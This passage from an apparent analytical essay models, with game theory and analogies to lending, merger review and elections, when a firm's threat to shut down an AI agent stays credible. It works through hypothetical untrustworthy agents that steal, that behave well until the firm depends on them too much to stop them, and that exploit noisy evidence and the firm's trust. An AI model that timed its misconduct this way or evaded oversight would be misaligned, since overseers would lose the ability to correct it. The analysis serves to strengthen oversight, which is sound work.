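Wolitzky also covers work that reaches similar answers without the speeches. Drew Fudenberg and others model a large population of players who learn by trial and error. Moves that never occur in equilibrium occur while players are still learning, so observers find out who tends to make them. One such model, by Daniel Clark and Fudenberg, predicts the same outcomes as D1 in games where all types have the same preferences over the observer's responses, as the agents do over staying in use and shutdown. This makes the test more believable for a developer whose agents run at thousands of firms and who can see which kinds were behind the breaches. A single firm with a single agent has no such record.

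The firm can also change the payoffs that D1 compares. If the agent can ask for an exception and get an answer before the factory stops, a trustworthy agent gains almost nothing by paying without permission. In the contextual-bandit oversight game, an AI can likewise ask before it acts, and asking can credibly signal what it knows. An untrustworthy agent that wants to steal gains little by asking, because someone then looks at the account. Since a trustworthy agent has no reason to risk a breach, the firm has good grounds for shutting down an agent that commits one.

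## Does shutting the AI down still pay once people depend on it?

So far the exit value has been fixed at −2. In practice it can fall as the firm comes to rely on its agent and its staff stop paying invoices by hand. Once the exit value is below the value of keeping an agent known to have misbehaved, the threat to shut it down is not credible.

### What counts against stopping

The exit value leaves out sunk costs, such as the money the agent sent to the wrong account and what the firm spent to install it. The theft is evidence about the agent, so it affects the firm's trust, *q*, rather than *s*.

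Past spending affects the exit value indirectly. Suppose connecting an agent to the firm's accounts costs 3. The firm has already paid this for its present agent and would have to pay it again for a replacement, which lowers the exit value. The exit value also accounts for the work left undone until something else takes over, and it depends on how good the replacement is.

Some switching costs are easy to measure. An AI service can store its processing of a long conversation to avoid rereading the whole text at every turn, but a new supplier has to start from the beginning. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, timed requests with and without this storage on a small open model running on a laptop's graphics card. With about 65,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier text, a request took 0.21 seconds if the text was in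 storage and 48 seconds if it wasn't. The slow request cost 237 times as much, but that was still less than a tenth of a cent, which would deter almost no one from switching.

The larger losses from a shutdown probably fall on people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access needed to stop a system but have no workable alternative to it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) explains in theory how this could happen. In its model, the benefit of using an AI is *P*/*C* + *rn*, where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, *n* is the level of adoption, and *r* measures how much each user gains from others using it too. Quality falls as adoption rises, because errors go unnoticed and people who delegate their work lose the ability to judge it. If *r* is large enough, using the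 AI becomes more attractive even as its work gets worse.

Dependence can also lower *b*, the value of keeping an untrustworthy agent. A firm that has handed an agent all its accounts has more to lose from dishonesty than one that has handed over only the petty cash. If *s* falls to −7 while *b* falls to −10, the firm would still shut down an agent it knew to be dishonest. Dependence therefore weakens the threat only when it lowers *s*, the value of stopping, more than it lowers *b*.

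### Why a bank lends again to a failing project

Economists call a similar problem in lending the soft budget constraint. János Kornai introduced the idea around 1980 to describe state-owned firms in socialist economies, which could run up losses because they expected the state to cover them. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, compare the theory with work on other commitment problems. The problem also occurs in market economies, and Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, cite the American government's bailouts in the savings and loan crisis.

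The standard model comes from Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*. It runs as follows:

1. An entrepreneur asks a bank for one unit of capital. She knows whether her project is good or poor, but the bank knows only the odds.
2. A good project finishes after one period and returns more than 1. A poor project has returned nothing by then and needs a second unit of capital to finish.
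3. The bank, which now knows which kind of project it has, either lends the second unit or lets the project die.

The bank takes whatever money the project makes, and the entrepreneur gets private benefits, such as perks and reputation. An entrepreneur with a poor project gains if it is finished but loses if the bank stops it halfway, so a credible threat to stop it would keep her from applying.

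To see why the threat fails, suppose a good project returns 1.5, and a finished poor project returns 1.6 on average, after the cost of supervising it. A poor project uses two units of capital, so it loses 0.4, and the bank would never knowingly start one. But once the first unit is spent, the bank loses 1 if it stops and only 0.4 if it lends again, so it lends again. In general, the bank gives a soft budget to any poor project that returns between 1 and 2, because such a project isn't worth starting but is worth finishing once the first unit is spent.

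Poor entrepreneurs can work this out, so they apply. If 60% of applicants are good, the bank makes 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.14 per applicant. A believable threat would keep the poor ones away, and the bank would then make 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, averaged over the same group. Without one, it makes less than half as much, even though each of its decisions is sensible.

Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to divide the capital between two banks with one unit each. The first bank then has nothing left to lend, and the entrepreneur has to ask the second. This matters only because the second bank can't see how closely the first has been supervising the project, and supervision affects the chance of success.

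Suppose that a finished poor project returns either 4 or nothing, and that a bank must spend 2.5*x*² on supervision to make the chance of success *x*. A bank that owns the whole return chooses *x* = 0.8, which yields 3.2 on average and costs 1.6, leaving the 1.6 used above. With two banks, the second must get its one unit of capital back on average. If it expects a success rate of 0.8, it asks for 1.25 out of the 4. The first bank then keeps only 2.75 if the project succeeds, so it supervises less, and the chance of success drops to 0.55. The second bank foresees this and asks for 1.82, which lowers the chance to 0.44. After a few more rounds, it would have to ask for more than 4, the most the project can return. It therefore refuses to lend, the project is shut down, and entrepreneurs with poor projects stop applying.

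With other numbers, the process settles before the deal collapses. Dividing the credit then works only if the poor project's return, at the lower level of supervision, is below 1. If the return is still above 1, the banks refinance the project anyway, and dividing the credit has only made supervision worse. Dewatripont and Maskin also mention a simpler reason dividing credit might help, which is that renegotiation gets harder as more parties have to agree.

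Dewatripont and Maskin note that a lender will refinance even more readily than a single profit-seeking bank if it also counts the entrepreneur's benefits. Maskin and Xu make the same point about a government that cares about employment.

Hard budgets can also deter good projects, though. Dewatripont and Maskin add a very profitable kind of project that also takes two periods and looks exactly like a poor one after the first. Small banks that refuse to refinance cut off both, so capable entrepreneurs choose quick projects with modest returns. This can happen no matter how rare incapable entrepreneurs are, because capable ones won't start a long project if they expect to lose funding halfway, so the only long projects a bank would see are poor ones. If long projects are lucrative enough and most entrepreneurs are capable, there is also an equilibrium with large, patient banks, which is better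 for the economy even though those banks finance some poor projects.

### From bad loans to bad agents

The overseer is in the bank's position, and the untrustworthy agent is the poor project. The match is close in some places and poor in others:

| Credit model | Shutdown game | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| First loan, now spent | Cost of deployment | The loan is a fixed sum, but dependence on an AI can go on growing |
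| Bank learns that the project is poor | Overseer sees a breach | A poor project can't pass for a good one, but an untrustworthy agent can |
| Second loan | Keeping the agent in use | A project stops without new money, but an agent runs until someone stops it |
| Entrepreneur applies | Developer offers the agent | The agent itself doesn't decide whether to be deployed |
| Second bank | Someone else whose consent the overseer needs | Consent to continue helps, but consent to stop does harm |
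| Loss on a poor project | Harm from an untrustworthy agent | The bank loses only its money, but an agent can harm outsiders |

A project ends if its two banks can't agree, but an AI agent keeps running if two managers must both approve a shutdown and can't agree. Dividing authority over an AI therefore strengthens the threat of shutdown only if both parties must consent to *continued use*, for example because the agent's permission to operate lapses unless a second body renews it.

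The threat also has different effects in the two settings. In the credit model it deters entrepreneurs with bad projects, so the bank funds only good ones, while in the shutdown game it makes untrustworthy agents comply, and the firm keeps using them without knowing they are untrustworthy. The entrepreneur is more like the agent's developer than the agent itself. A developer that knows its product is unreliable may not offer it to a firm that is sure to drop it after the first breach. This deters the developer only if a cancelled contract leaves it worse off than no contract. If it keeps a large fee even after cancellation, it will sell the product anyway.

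The warning about quick returns applies well here. An honest agent that reorganises a firm's accounts may cause a month of confusion before it saves any money, and an agent that is doing the job badly may cause the same confusion. A firm that can easily stop using an agent will be tempted to stop both, and a developer who expects this will build agents that never try anything whose benefits come late.

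It is harder to say whether a regulator would be less willing than the firm to shut the agent down. A regulator may count the losses of every customer who relies on the agent, which is a reason to keep it running. But it may also count the harm the agent does to outsiders, and that favors a shutdown. The credit model has no counterpart to this harm.

### An exit value that falls every month

Now suppose the firm's exit value starts at −2 and falls by 1 a month, as staff forget how to do the work and more of the business runs through the agent. The value of keeping an untrustworthy agent stays at −6.

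| Months in use | Exit value, *s* | Gain from shutting down a known offender, *s* − *b* | Shutdown threshold, *q\** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −3 | 3 | 0.19 |
| 2 | −4 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 3 | −5 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 4 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −7 | −1 | none |

In month four the firm becomes indifferent between shutting down an AI it knows has misbehaved and keeping it. After that it prefers to keep the AI, so the threat of shutdown is no longer credible.

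An untrustworthy agent that breaks a rule in the first month gets 2, and the firm shuts it down. If it waits until month five, it gets 2 for the breach and 5 for staying in use, because the firm will no longer act. Waiting is better unless the agent discounts the future by more than about 22% a month, which would make 7 in five months worth less to it than 2 today. This calculation leaves out whatever the agent gains from being in use in the meantime, which would make waiting even more attractive. A patient agent therefore behaves perfectly for as long as the threat lasts, so the firm can't tell from its clean record whether it is trustworthy.

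A firm that sees this coming could leave early. At a trust of 0.6, keeping the agent is worth 3.6 and leaving is worth −2 at best, so with the original payoffs the firm should stay, even though its threat will soon stop being credible. Now suppose the firm discovers, soon after deployment, that the first unpunished breach would do a further 20 of damage. Staying is then worth 3.6 − 0.4 × 20 = −4.4. Leaving is worth −2 at once, −3 after one month and −4 after two, all better than staying. After three months, the firm depends on the agent so much that leaving is worth −5, so it does better to stay, even though the danger is the same as before.

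The firm also can't plan to leave in two months, because an agent that can predict the departure has nothing to lose by breaking the rules in the first month. The firm should leave only if it can do so without notice.

The firm can instead limit its dependence by keeping enough trained clerks to stop the exit value from falling below −5. The value doesn't have to stay at −2, because at −5 shutting down a known offender still saves the firm 1, and an agent that knows this will go on complying. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends measures of this kind: independent fallback systems, deliberately retained human expertise, and tested transition procedures. These measures cost money every month and look wasteful as long as the agent behaves, but a firm that cuts them removes the agent's reason to comply.

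The table shows month four as the last in which the firm's threat is credible, but a real firm would not know in advance which month that was. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, makes this argument about governments that may one day want to restrain AI development as a whole. He lists society's growing dependence on AI among the ways they could lose that option and rates it as difficult to reverse. He recommends acting early because nobody can say in advance when the option will be lost. He also suggests that restraint would be less disruptive if governments stopped the development of new systems but let people keep using existing ones. The firm could do something similar by taking away the agent's access to bank accounts but letting it continue the filing, which would cost less than a full shutdown.

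### When nobody can know without going ahead

An overseer often can't learn what an activity will do until it has started, and by then it is hard to undo. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study a regulator in this position. Their leading example is Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, which the American and European authorities approved in 2014. Six years later, the American regulator sued Facebook.

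In the model, a firm proposes an activity whose value to society is uncertain. If the regulator allows it and the firm goes ahead, everyone learns the true value after one period. The regulator can then order the firm to undo the activity at a cost of *k*. The regulator will do so only if the harm still to come is greater than *k*, so it lets some activities continue that it wishes it had blocked.

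The regulator should block the activity at the outset only if it is harmful on average and *k* is above a certain level. The shutdown game gives a similar answer. Suppose that the overseer's trust is 0.3 and that untrustworthy agents reveal themselves in the first month without doing much damage. If the overseer could not exit, deployment would be worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 6 = −1.2. If exit means a loss of 2, deployment is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, and the overseer should try the agent. If exit means a loss of 5, deployment is worth −0.5, and the overseer should refuse. The break-even loss is about 4.3. The case for "deploy it and see" therefore depends on the overseer being able to stop without losing much and on bad agents revealing themselves, which a patient one won't do.

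The regulator sometimes does better by promising never to review the activity again. In a numerical example from Ottaviani and Wickelgren, the activity's value to society is equally likely to be anything from −0.5 to 1 per period, the second period counts double, and undoing the activity costs 0.5. The firm's profit is higher the worse the activity is for society. Suppose it is 0.1 minus a quarter of the social value, which is within the range they consider. If the regulator reviews the activity after the first period, it will undo it one time in six, in the cases where the firm would have earned the most. The firm's expected profit is then about −0.04, so it never starts, and society gets nothing. If the regulator gives up its right to review, the firm's expected profit is about 0.11, so it goes ahead, and society gains 0.75 on average.

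If the firm had gone ahead despite the review, society would have gained 0.79, so the regulator gives up an expected 0.04 to secure 0.75. This solves a problem that Ottaviani and Wickelgren call a chilling effect. The problem arises only when the activity is good on average and the firm would otherwise stay away.

Even then, compensating the firm for a reversal would be better than promising not to look. In this example, a payment of 0.22 would be enough to make the firm start. The regulator could also promise to undo only the very worst outcomes, but Ottaviani and Wickelgren think such a promise is much harder to keep, because outsiders can easily see whether a regulator has reversed an approval but not easily what standard it applied.

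For AI, this argument applies to a developer who might not build a useful system for fear of losing the investment, but not to an agent that needs deterring. In the basic model, the activity's value stays the same whether or not anyone checks. An untrustworthy agent's conduct depends on whether anyone will check, so a promise never to check again would invite it to break the rules from the first day.

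Ottaviani and Wickelgren also show that a firm able to influence the cost of undoing its activity will make that cost higher than is good for society, because a higher cost makes a reversal less likely. They suggest that Facebook's integration of its platform with WhatsApp's had this effect. If the regulator ignores the firm's own losses, the firm will try to raise the costs that a reversal imposes on others. An AI supplier could deliberately raise those costs, and so lower the exit value, by storing its customers' records in a form that only its own products can read.

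### Stopping before the terms get worse

The patient agent benefits from a shift in power. In month one the firm can stop it at a loss it can tolerate, but by month five it can't. Mohseni analyses a similar shift between humanity and AI as a whole. At first, humans and AI divide resources on terms that reflect how much the AI still needs humans. Humans can then keep those terms by halting the transition to more capable and independent AI. If they let it continue, the two sides bargain again, and the AI may then need humans less and have more bargaining power.

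Humans halt if the bargain after the transition would give them less than they have now. Mohseni proves that if they halt at given levels of AI independence, AI bargaining power and human losses from conflict, they also halt at any higher levels at which the two sides could still reach an agreement. Halting may leave both sides worse off than they could be. Suppose that humans now get 6 and the AI gets 4, and that after the transition there would be 100 to share. If humans got 10 and the AI 90, both would be better off than under a halt. But humans expect that an AI with that much power would leave them only 3, so they halt and keep their 6. If the AI could bind itself in advance to hand over 10, they would let it continue. Mohseni shows that when the AI can make binding promises about its later share, humans halt only when halting is efficient.

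The firm that left early because of the 20 points of damage was in the same position. It got −2 when it could have had 3.6, and an untrustworthy agent got 0 when it could have had 5. Both would have gained if the agent had been able to rule out that one breach for good. The agent's promise alone would give the firm no assurance, since an untrustworthy agent would make the same promise as a trustworthy one. The two cases differ in timing. A halt in Mohseni's model preserves what humans already have, so they lose nothing by waiting until just before the transition, while the firm loses more the longer it waits.

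An AI that cares enough about humans makes the promise unnecessary, because it would treat them well anyway. But caring somewhat may not help. In Mohseni's worked example, wasteful halts occur in 65% of the later situations he considers when the AI doesn't care about humans at all. The figure rises to 86% when the AI gives human welfare a weight of 0.8 out of 1, and reaches zero only at a weight of about 0.998. The figure rises because a moderately caring AI offers humans a very good deal in the first period, which leaves them with more to lose by going on. These percentages depend on the numbers he chose and are not forecasts.

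Mohseni is cautious about binding promises because the mechanism would have to constrain a party that may later be able to outwit whoever enforces it. It is most likely to work if humans set it up early, while they can still refuse to continue.

### When a replacement is easy to find

All this assumes that the firm has little to fall back on if it stops the agent. The exit value changes considerably if several suppliers sell agents that are about equally good. Suppose the firm can replace its agent with one from another developer that it also trusts at 0.6. The new agent is worth 3.6 to the firm, so the exit value is 3.6 minus the cost of switching.

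With the numbers used so far, the threat then works at any switching cost from zero up to 9.6, because below 9.6 the firm would rather switch than keep a proven offender. Because switching always costs something, the firm would also rather keep an agent with a clean record than replace it with an equally doubtful one. A competitive market therefore supports both the threat and the assurance that good conduct will be rewarded. The starting value of −2 corresponds to a switching cost of 5.6, and the threat made by the firm in the table stopped being credible because that cost rose by 1 a month. If competition had kept the cost from rising, the patient agent would have gained nothing by waiting.

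In July 2026, a customer who wanted to leave OpenAI or Anthropic could have found a model nearly as good for less money. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares the leading models as of that month, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Kimi K3 ranked third on a widely used index of ability. Running the index's full set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

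It is less clear whether customers can move that easily. In a survey that *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports, 170 active users of AI chat assistants used an average of 2.83 each, which suggests that they can switch easily. But they were a technically minded group, and opening another chat window is much easier than replacing an agent that runs a payments department. Among businesses, according to figures cited in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), only 11% of teams changed their model provider within a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a provider they already had. Firms tend to add suppliers and seldom drop one. A second supplier helps keep the threat of shutdown credible if it could take over the first one's work, but it helps little when a firm uses one supplier for payments and another for marketing.

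*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) argues that a business that has built its product around one model's features can depend on a single provider even when the market has many. Software that sends requests to whichever model the customer chooses may reduce this dependence over time. Taboga likewise lists switching costs, bundling with other products and contractual trust among the things that protect established suppliers when an equally good model appears.

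Competition also helps only if the alternatives are trustworthy enough. A breach by one agent may lower the firm's trust in the others, especially if their developers trained them in similar ways. Suppliers that run copies of the same model are hardly alternatives. With a switching cost of 5.6, the firm will replace a proven offender only if its trust in the replacement is above 0.35. If the breach lowers its trust in every agent on the market to 0.3, it will keep the offender, because switching would cost 5.6 and the new agent would probably be no better.

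A regulator faces a further difficulty because it may have to stop an agent for all its customers at once. Other suppliers will have capacity for one firm that switches, but they may not have enough for thousands in the same week. Taboga reports that Moonshot AI had to temporarily stop taking new subscriptions when Kimi K3 came out because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

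## How does unverified trust in the AI weaken the threat?

In the basic game, trust never protected an offender, because the firm saw every breach and a breach proved the agent untrustworthy. Real overseers mostly see only results. If money is missing at the end of the month, either the agent took it or somebody paid the same invoice twice. A firm that trusts its agent will tend to suspect a double payment, and an untrustworthy agent can count on that when it steals.

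### Bad results and bad conduct

Suppose the firm sees only whether the month ended well or badly. The month ends badly with probability ε = 0.05 if the agent complies and β = 0.8 if it defects, so a bad result can be an accident, and one month in five ends well despite a breach. As before, prior trust is 0.6, the firm prefers shutdown when its trust is below *q\** = 0.25, and an untrustworthy agent gets 2 from a breach and 5 from staying in use.

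The threat now cannot deter every untrustworthy agent. If they all complied, both types would have bad months equally often, so the firm could not use a bad month to tell which type it had. Its trust would stay at 0.6, and it would keep the agent. An untrustworthy agent that foresees this takes the 2. The same holds whenever trust is above the threshold and accidents sometimes happen, however rarely.

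The untrustworthy agents can't all defect either. If they did, the firm's trust after a bad month would fall to (0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.09, and it would shut the agent down. An untrustworthy agent would then do better by complying, which would be worth 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, than by defecting, which would be worth 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.

The only equilibrium is therefore a mixed one. If untrustworthy agents defect with probability *z*, they have a bad month with probability ε + *z*(β − ε). For the firm to be indifferent after a bad month, its trust must land exactly on the threshold:

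pε / (pε + (1 − p)(ε + z(β − ε))) = q*

Solving for *z* gives

z = [(1 − q*)pε / (q*(1 − p)) − ε] / (β − ε)

which is 0.233 in the example. The agent has to be indifferent too. Defecting instead of complying raises its chance of a bad month by β − ε, so if the firm shuts down after a bad month with probability *r*, the extra risk costs the agent (β − ε)*rv*. Setting this equal to *g* gives *r* = *g* / ((β − ε)*v*) = 2 / (0.75 × 5) = 0.533.

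Out of 1,000 agents, 600 are trustworthy, and 30 of those have a bad month by accident. About 93 of the 400 untrustworthy agents defect. Around 75 of the defectors have a bad month, as do 15 of the untrustworthy agents that comply. The firm therefore faces 120 bad months, a quarter of them from trustworthy agents, and shuts down 64 agents, 16 of them trustworthy. Without noise, the same threat at the same level of trust deterred all 400 untrustworthy agents.

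Noise also lowers the largest temptation the threat can outweigh. Even if the firm shut the AI down after every bad month, the threat could not outweigh a gain above (β − ε)*v* = 3.75, compared with the earlier limit of 5.

### Trust excuses bad news

The formula for *z* rises with *p*, so the more the firm trusts its agent, the more likely an untrustworthy agent is to defect.

| Prior trust, *p* | Share of untrustworthy agents that defect, *z* | Breaches per 100 agents | Chance of shutdown after a bad month |
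|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 1.3 | 53% |
| 0.4 | 7% | 4.0 | 53% |
| 0.6 | 23% | 9.3 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 73% | 14.7 | 53% |
| 0.842 | 100% | 15.8 | 53% at most |
| 0.9 | 100% | 10.0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 100% | 5.0 | 0 |

If the firm's trust in the agent is 0.6, the odds that the agent is trustworthy are 3 to 2, and the firm will shut it down only if those odds fall below 1 to 3. A bad month lowers the odds more if untrustworthy agents have bad months much more often than trustworthy ones. If few untrustworthy agents defect, the difference is small, and a trusting firm attributes the bad month to luck. The more the firm trusts the agent, the more untrustworthy agents have to defect before a bad month leads to a shutdown.

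Even when every untrustworthy agent defects, untrustworthy agents have bad months only 16 times as often as trustworthy ones (0.8 against 0.05), so one bad month divides the odds that the agent is trustworthy by at most 16. If those odds start above 16 to 3, a trust of 0.842, one bad month can't lower them to 1 to 3, where the firm would shut the agent down. At a trust of 0.9, for example, a bad month still leaves trust at 0.36. Untrustworthy agents know that one bad month won't get them shut down when trust is above 0.842, so they all defect.

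The overall rate of misconduct, (1 − *p*)*z*, depends on both how many agents are untrustworthy and how many of those misbehave. Below the limit it simplifies to ε(*p* − *q\**) / (*q\**(β − ε)), which rises linearly with *p*. Raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.842 removes more than half of the untrustworthy agents, but the misconduct rate rises by about 70%, to a peak of 0.158. Beyond that point every untrustworthy agent misbehaves, so having fewer of them reduces misconduct. The rate doesn't fall below its level at 0.6 until *p* passes 0.907.

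The firm still gains overall from better agents. Between those two levels of trust, the average value of keeping the agent rises from 3.6 to about 7.5, and the firm would have to lose 60 per breach to cancel that gain. A firm that expected to lose that much wouldn't have deployed the agent. But if the damage falls on other people, a regulator has reason to worry about the extra breaches even though the firm doesn't.

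All this assumes that the firm's trust is accurate, so that 60 in 100 agents are trustworthy when it believes 0.6, but unverified trust may be wrong. If the firm believes 0.9 when the true share is 0.6, and the agents know what it believes, all 40 untrustworthy agents in every 100 defect and the firm excuses them. If its trust were accurate, about 9 would defect. A developer running a hundred agents would soon notice 35 bad months where it expected 12 or 13, but a firm with one agent sees only one bad month, which could be bad luck.

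Dependence also weakens the threat sooner when the evidence is noisy. In the earlier example, the exit value fell by 1 a month and the threat held until month four. With the noisy evidence and trust of 0.6, the share of untrustworthy agents that defect in a single play of the game is 23% at the starting exit value, 37% at the value reached after one month and 63% after two. After three months it is 100%, because the threshold has dropped to 0.06 and no single bad month can push trust that low. When breaches were plain to see, the firm could maintain the threat by keeping enough clerks to hold the exit value at −5. With noisy evidence, it would have to hold the value above about −4.6.

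A firm can get better evidence by catching more breaches or by having fewer innocent failures, and the second helps far more. Raising the detection rate β from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts breaches from 9.3 to 7.8 per 100 agents. Lowering the innocent failure rate ε from 0.05 to 0.01 instead cuts them to 1.8 and raises the limit from 0.842 to 0.964. Accidents make an untrustworthy agent harder to identify, so a payment system that rejects duplicate invoices strengthens the threat more than better breach detection does.

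### Choosing good agents or punishing bad conduct

Maskin and Tirole describe two benefits of elections, disciplining officials and removing bad ones, and political scientists disagree about which matters more. Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter first published in 1999, calls an official accountable if there is an understanding that she will act on the voters' behalf and they can sanction or reward her for how she does it. He doubted that elections do much sanctioning.

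His argument, as later writers usually read it, is that the past term is over by election day, so a voter who looks ahead will choose whichever candidate promises more, even if the incumbent did badly and deserves to lose. A rule such as "vote out anyone who lets taxes rise" may be a good threat, but the voter will drop it whenever the incumbent still looks better than the challenger. The firm with an agent at 0.6 is in the same position after a bad month that it thinks was an accident. Shutting the agent down might set a useful example, but the firm would lose an agent it wants to keep.

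If every agent were equally tempted and the firm could replace any agent with an identical one at no cost, the conflict would disappear. The firm would lose nothing by dropping an agent after a bad month, so it could follow whatever rule it had announced. Once agents differ, or switching costs something, the firm has a reason to care which agent it has next.

Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019), in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, reply that punishing bad conduct and choosing better officials call for the same vote if politicians differ in whether they are tempted at all. Bad conduct then reveals a bad type, so a voter who only wants a better official for the next term will still remove the offender. The shutdown game without noise worked the same way.

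Noise brings the conflict back, even with the same types. The reply needs bad conduct to be visible, or at least needs bad results to be evidence of a bad type. Bad results are evidence only to the extent that bad types misbehave. If the threat worked perfectly, every bad result would be an accident, and the firm would have no forward-looking reason to punish it. So selection can support some punishment, and the mixed equilibrium has just enough misconduct to give the firm a reason to punish.

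Aruoba and his co-authors also tried to measure how strong the effect is, using American governors limited to two terms. In their model, good governors always work hard and bad ones do so only if it helps them get re-elected, while voters see performance, which depends partly on luck. From governors' approval ratings, they estimate that 52% of governors are good and that the prospect of a second term makes 27% of the bad ones work hard in their first term, well below the 77% of untrustworthy agents that comply in the example. Part of the reason is that election results also depend on factors unrelated to governors' work, which on average favour the incumbent. If voters could see effort perfectly, the share of bad governors who work hard would rise only to 42%. If election results also no longer depended on unrelated factors, every bad governor would work hard.

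A simple comparison of first-term and second-term governors would have missed all this, because the effects largely cancel. Bad governors behave themselves in their first term, which improves first-term performance. Voters then remove some of them, which improves second-term performance, but those who passed for good stop trying, which worsens it. The raw data show no significant difference in approval between all first-term governors and those in their last term, so the estimates depend heavily on the model and on approval ratings being a fair measure of performance.

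About two thirds of what voters gain from allowing a second term comes from better behaviour in the first, and the rest from keeping better governors. For the firm, any gain from the shutdown threat comes from preventing breaches. After a bad month, the firm is indifferent between shutting the AI down and keeping it, so the shutdowns themselves don't improve its prospects, and the average value of the last period stays at 3.6.

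### Can voters punish someone they would rather keep?

Meirowitz (2003), in *Accountability and representation in repeated elections with uncertain policy constraints*, disputes Fearon's conclusion. His opening example is the budget that Michael Bloomberg proposed in 2002 as the new mayor of New York. Money was short, and voters could see the cuts but couldn't tell whether the city's finances required them or the mayor preferred them. In the model, two parties each care about a different issue, such as defence or social spending, and voters want some of both. Only the party in office knows how much of one the country must give up to get more of the other.

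If voters follow a fixed rule about which policies earn re-election, they get partial control. The government serves them well when circumstances favour its own issue, and otherwise bends policy its own way and blames circumstances. Voters do better if the probability of re-election falls smoothly as policy moves away from what they want. When office is valuable enough, this gives them full control, and they no longer care which party governs.

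That last condition makes the punishment credible, because voters will vote a party out with some set probability only if they are indifferent between it and the alternative. The shutdown game has the same solution in one special case, when the firm can replace its agent at no cost with another that it trusts equally. Keeping and replacing are then both worth 3.6, the threshold rises to 0.6, and *z* is zero. The firm loses nothing by punishing accidents, so no untrustworthy agent needs to defect to give it a reason to punish. With a switching cost of 1, only 2% of untrustworthy agents defect, compared with 23% at the original cost of 5.6. A good market for replacements therefore has much the same effect as better evidence, provided the bad month doesn't also lower the firm's trust in the replacements.

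So Fearon's conclusion is strongest where the incumbent is clearly better than the alternative. When Meirowitz lets the parties' popularity vary for reasons unrelated to policy, he too finds that a currently popular government is harder to control and serves itself more.

An AI agent can be popular in the same way, perhaps because it is unusually fast or the staff like working with it. If this makes keeping it worth 2 more to the firm, whether or not it is trustworthy, then *a* is 12, *b* is −4, and the shutdown threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The share of untrustworthy agents that defect rises from 23% to 63%. If this bonus is 3, the firm never shuts down after one bad month, and all untrustworthy agents defect. The bonus has nothing to do with honesty, but like trust, it makes the firm more willing to keep the agent after a bad month. A developer that makes its agent more useful without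 making it more trustworthy therefore weakens its customers' threats, though the customers may still be glad to have the better product.

### Good behaviour that hides character

A threat can destroy the evidence it depends on, as the mixed equilibrium shows. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) shows how general this problem is. In its model, a politician's results depend on her effort, her ability and luck. Voters see only the results, and they re-elect her if they then think she is more likely than her challenger to be able. She doesn't know her own ability either, so she can't use her effort to signal it. Any change in what voters learn comes from how effort and ability combine.

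Effort and ability are *substitutes* if the gap between able and less able politicians shrinks as both work harder, and *complements* if it grows. The paper's example of ability is a politician's good relationship with the civil service. If her job is to design an ambitious reform, extra work on the design achieves more when her officials carry it out willingly, so effort and ability are complements. If her job is to monitor the officials, extra effort matters more when she can't count on them, so the two are substitutes.

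Anything that makes politicians work harder, such as higher pay, makes results more informative about ability in the first case and less informative in the second, the case of substitutes. "More informative" has the statistician David Blackwell's strict meaning here: a decision-maker with the better evidence could do at least as well in any decision. With substitutes, voters get more effort but are less able to pick capable politicians, and they can end up worse off overall.

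In the shutdown game, trustworthiness is an extreme substitute for effort. Untrustworthy agents that defect have bad months 80% of the time, compared with 5% for trustworthy agents, but the gap disappears when they comply. Competence may well work the other way. On a hard task, a careless expert and a careless beginner can both produce rubbish, and the difference shows only when both try. A threat of shutdown that makes agents try harder could then help the firm find out which are competent while hiding which are honest. After a year of excellent work, the firm may have learned a lot about its agent's competence but nothing about its honesty.

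Better monitoring doesn't avoid this, because agents respond to it. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters* (2023) argues that when voters become better informed, politicians change what they do, which sometimes makes policy worse and sometimes leaves voters with less information when they choose. The first problem doesn't arise in the noisy game, where cutting accidents from 5% to 1% sharply reduces breaches, which is good for the firm. But it doesn't help the firm choose which agents to keep. Untrustworthy agents defect less often, trust after a bad month is again 0.25, and the last period is still worth 3.6.

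### Trust also reduces checking

So far the firm has received its evidence for free. If it has to pay for evidence, trust weakens the threat in a second way, because a firm that trusts its agent sees less reason to buy any.

In the earlier example, where reading the logs cost 0.08 and catching a breach saved 4, reading is worth the money only if at least 2 in every 100 agents are in breach. That is 5% of the untrustworthy agents at a trust of 0.6, and 20% at 0.9. The overall breach rate stays at 2% up to a trust of 0.98. Above that, reading would not be worth the money even if every untrustworthy agent defected, so they all do. If the trust is accurate, at most 2 agents in 100 defect. But if the firm's trust is 0.99 and the true share of trustworthy agents is 0.6, 40 in 100 defect and the firm doesn't read the logs.

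Lukyanov (2025), in *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, studies checking over many periods. In the firm's terms, his assumptions are these:

- Each month the agent reports truthfully or deceives the firm, and the firm either trusts the report or pays to check it.
- A check shows without error what the agent did that month. If the firm doesn't check, it learns nothing.
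- The agent can see whether the firm checked.
- Some agents are always honest, and some firms always check. Each side is unsure which kind it faces.
- If the firm catches a deception, it ends the relationship.

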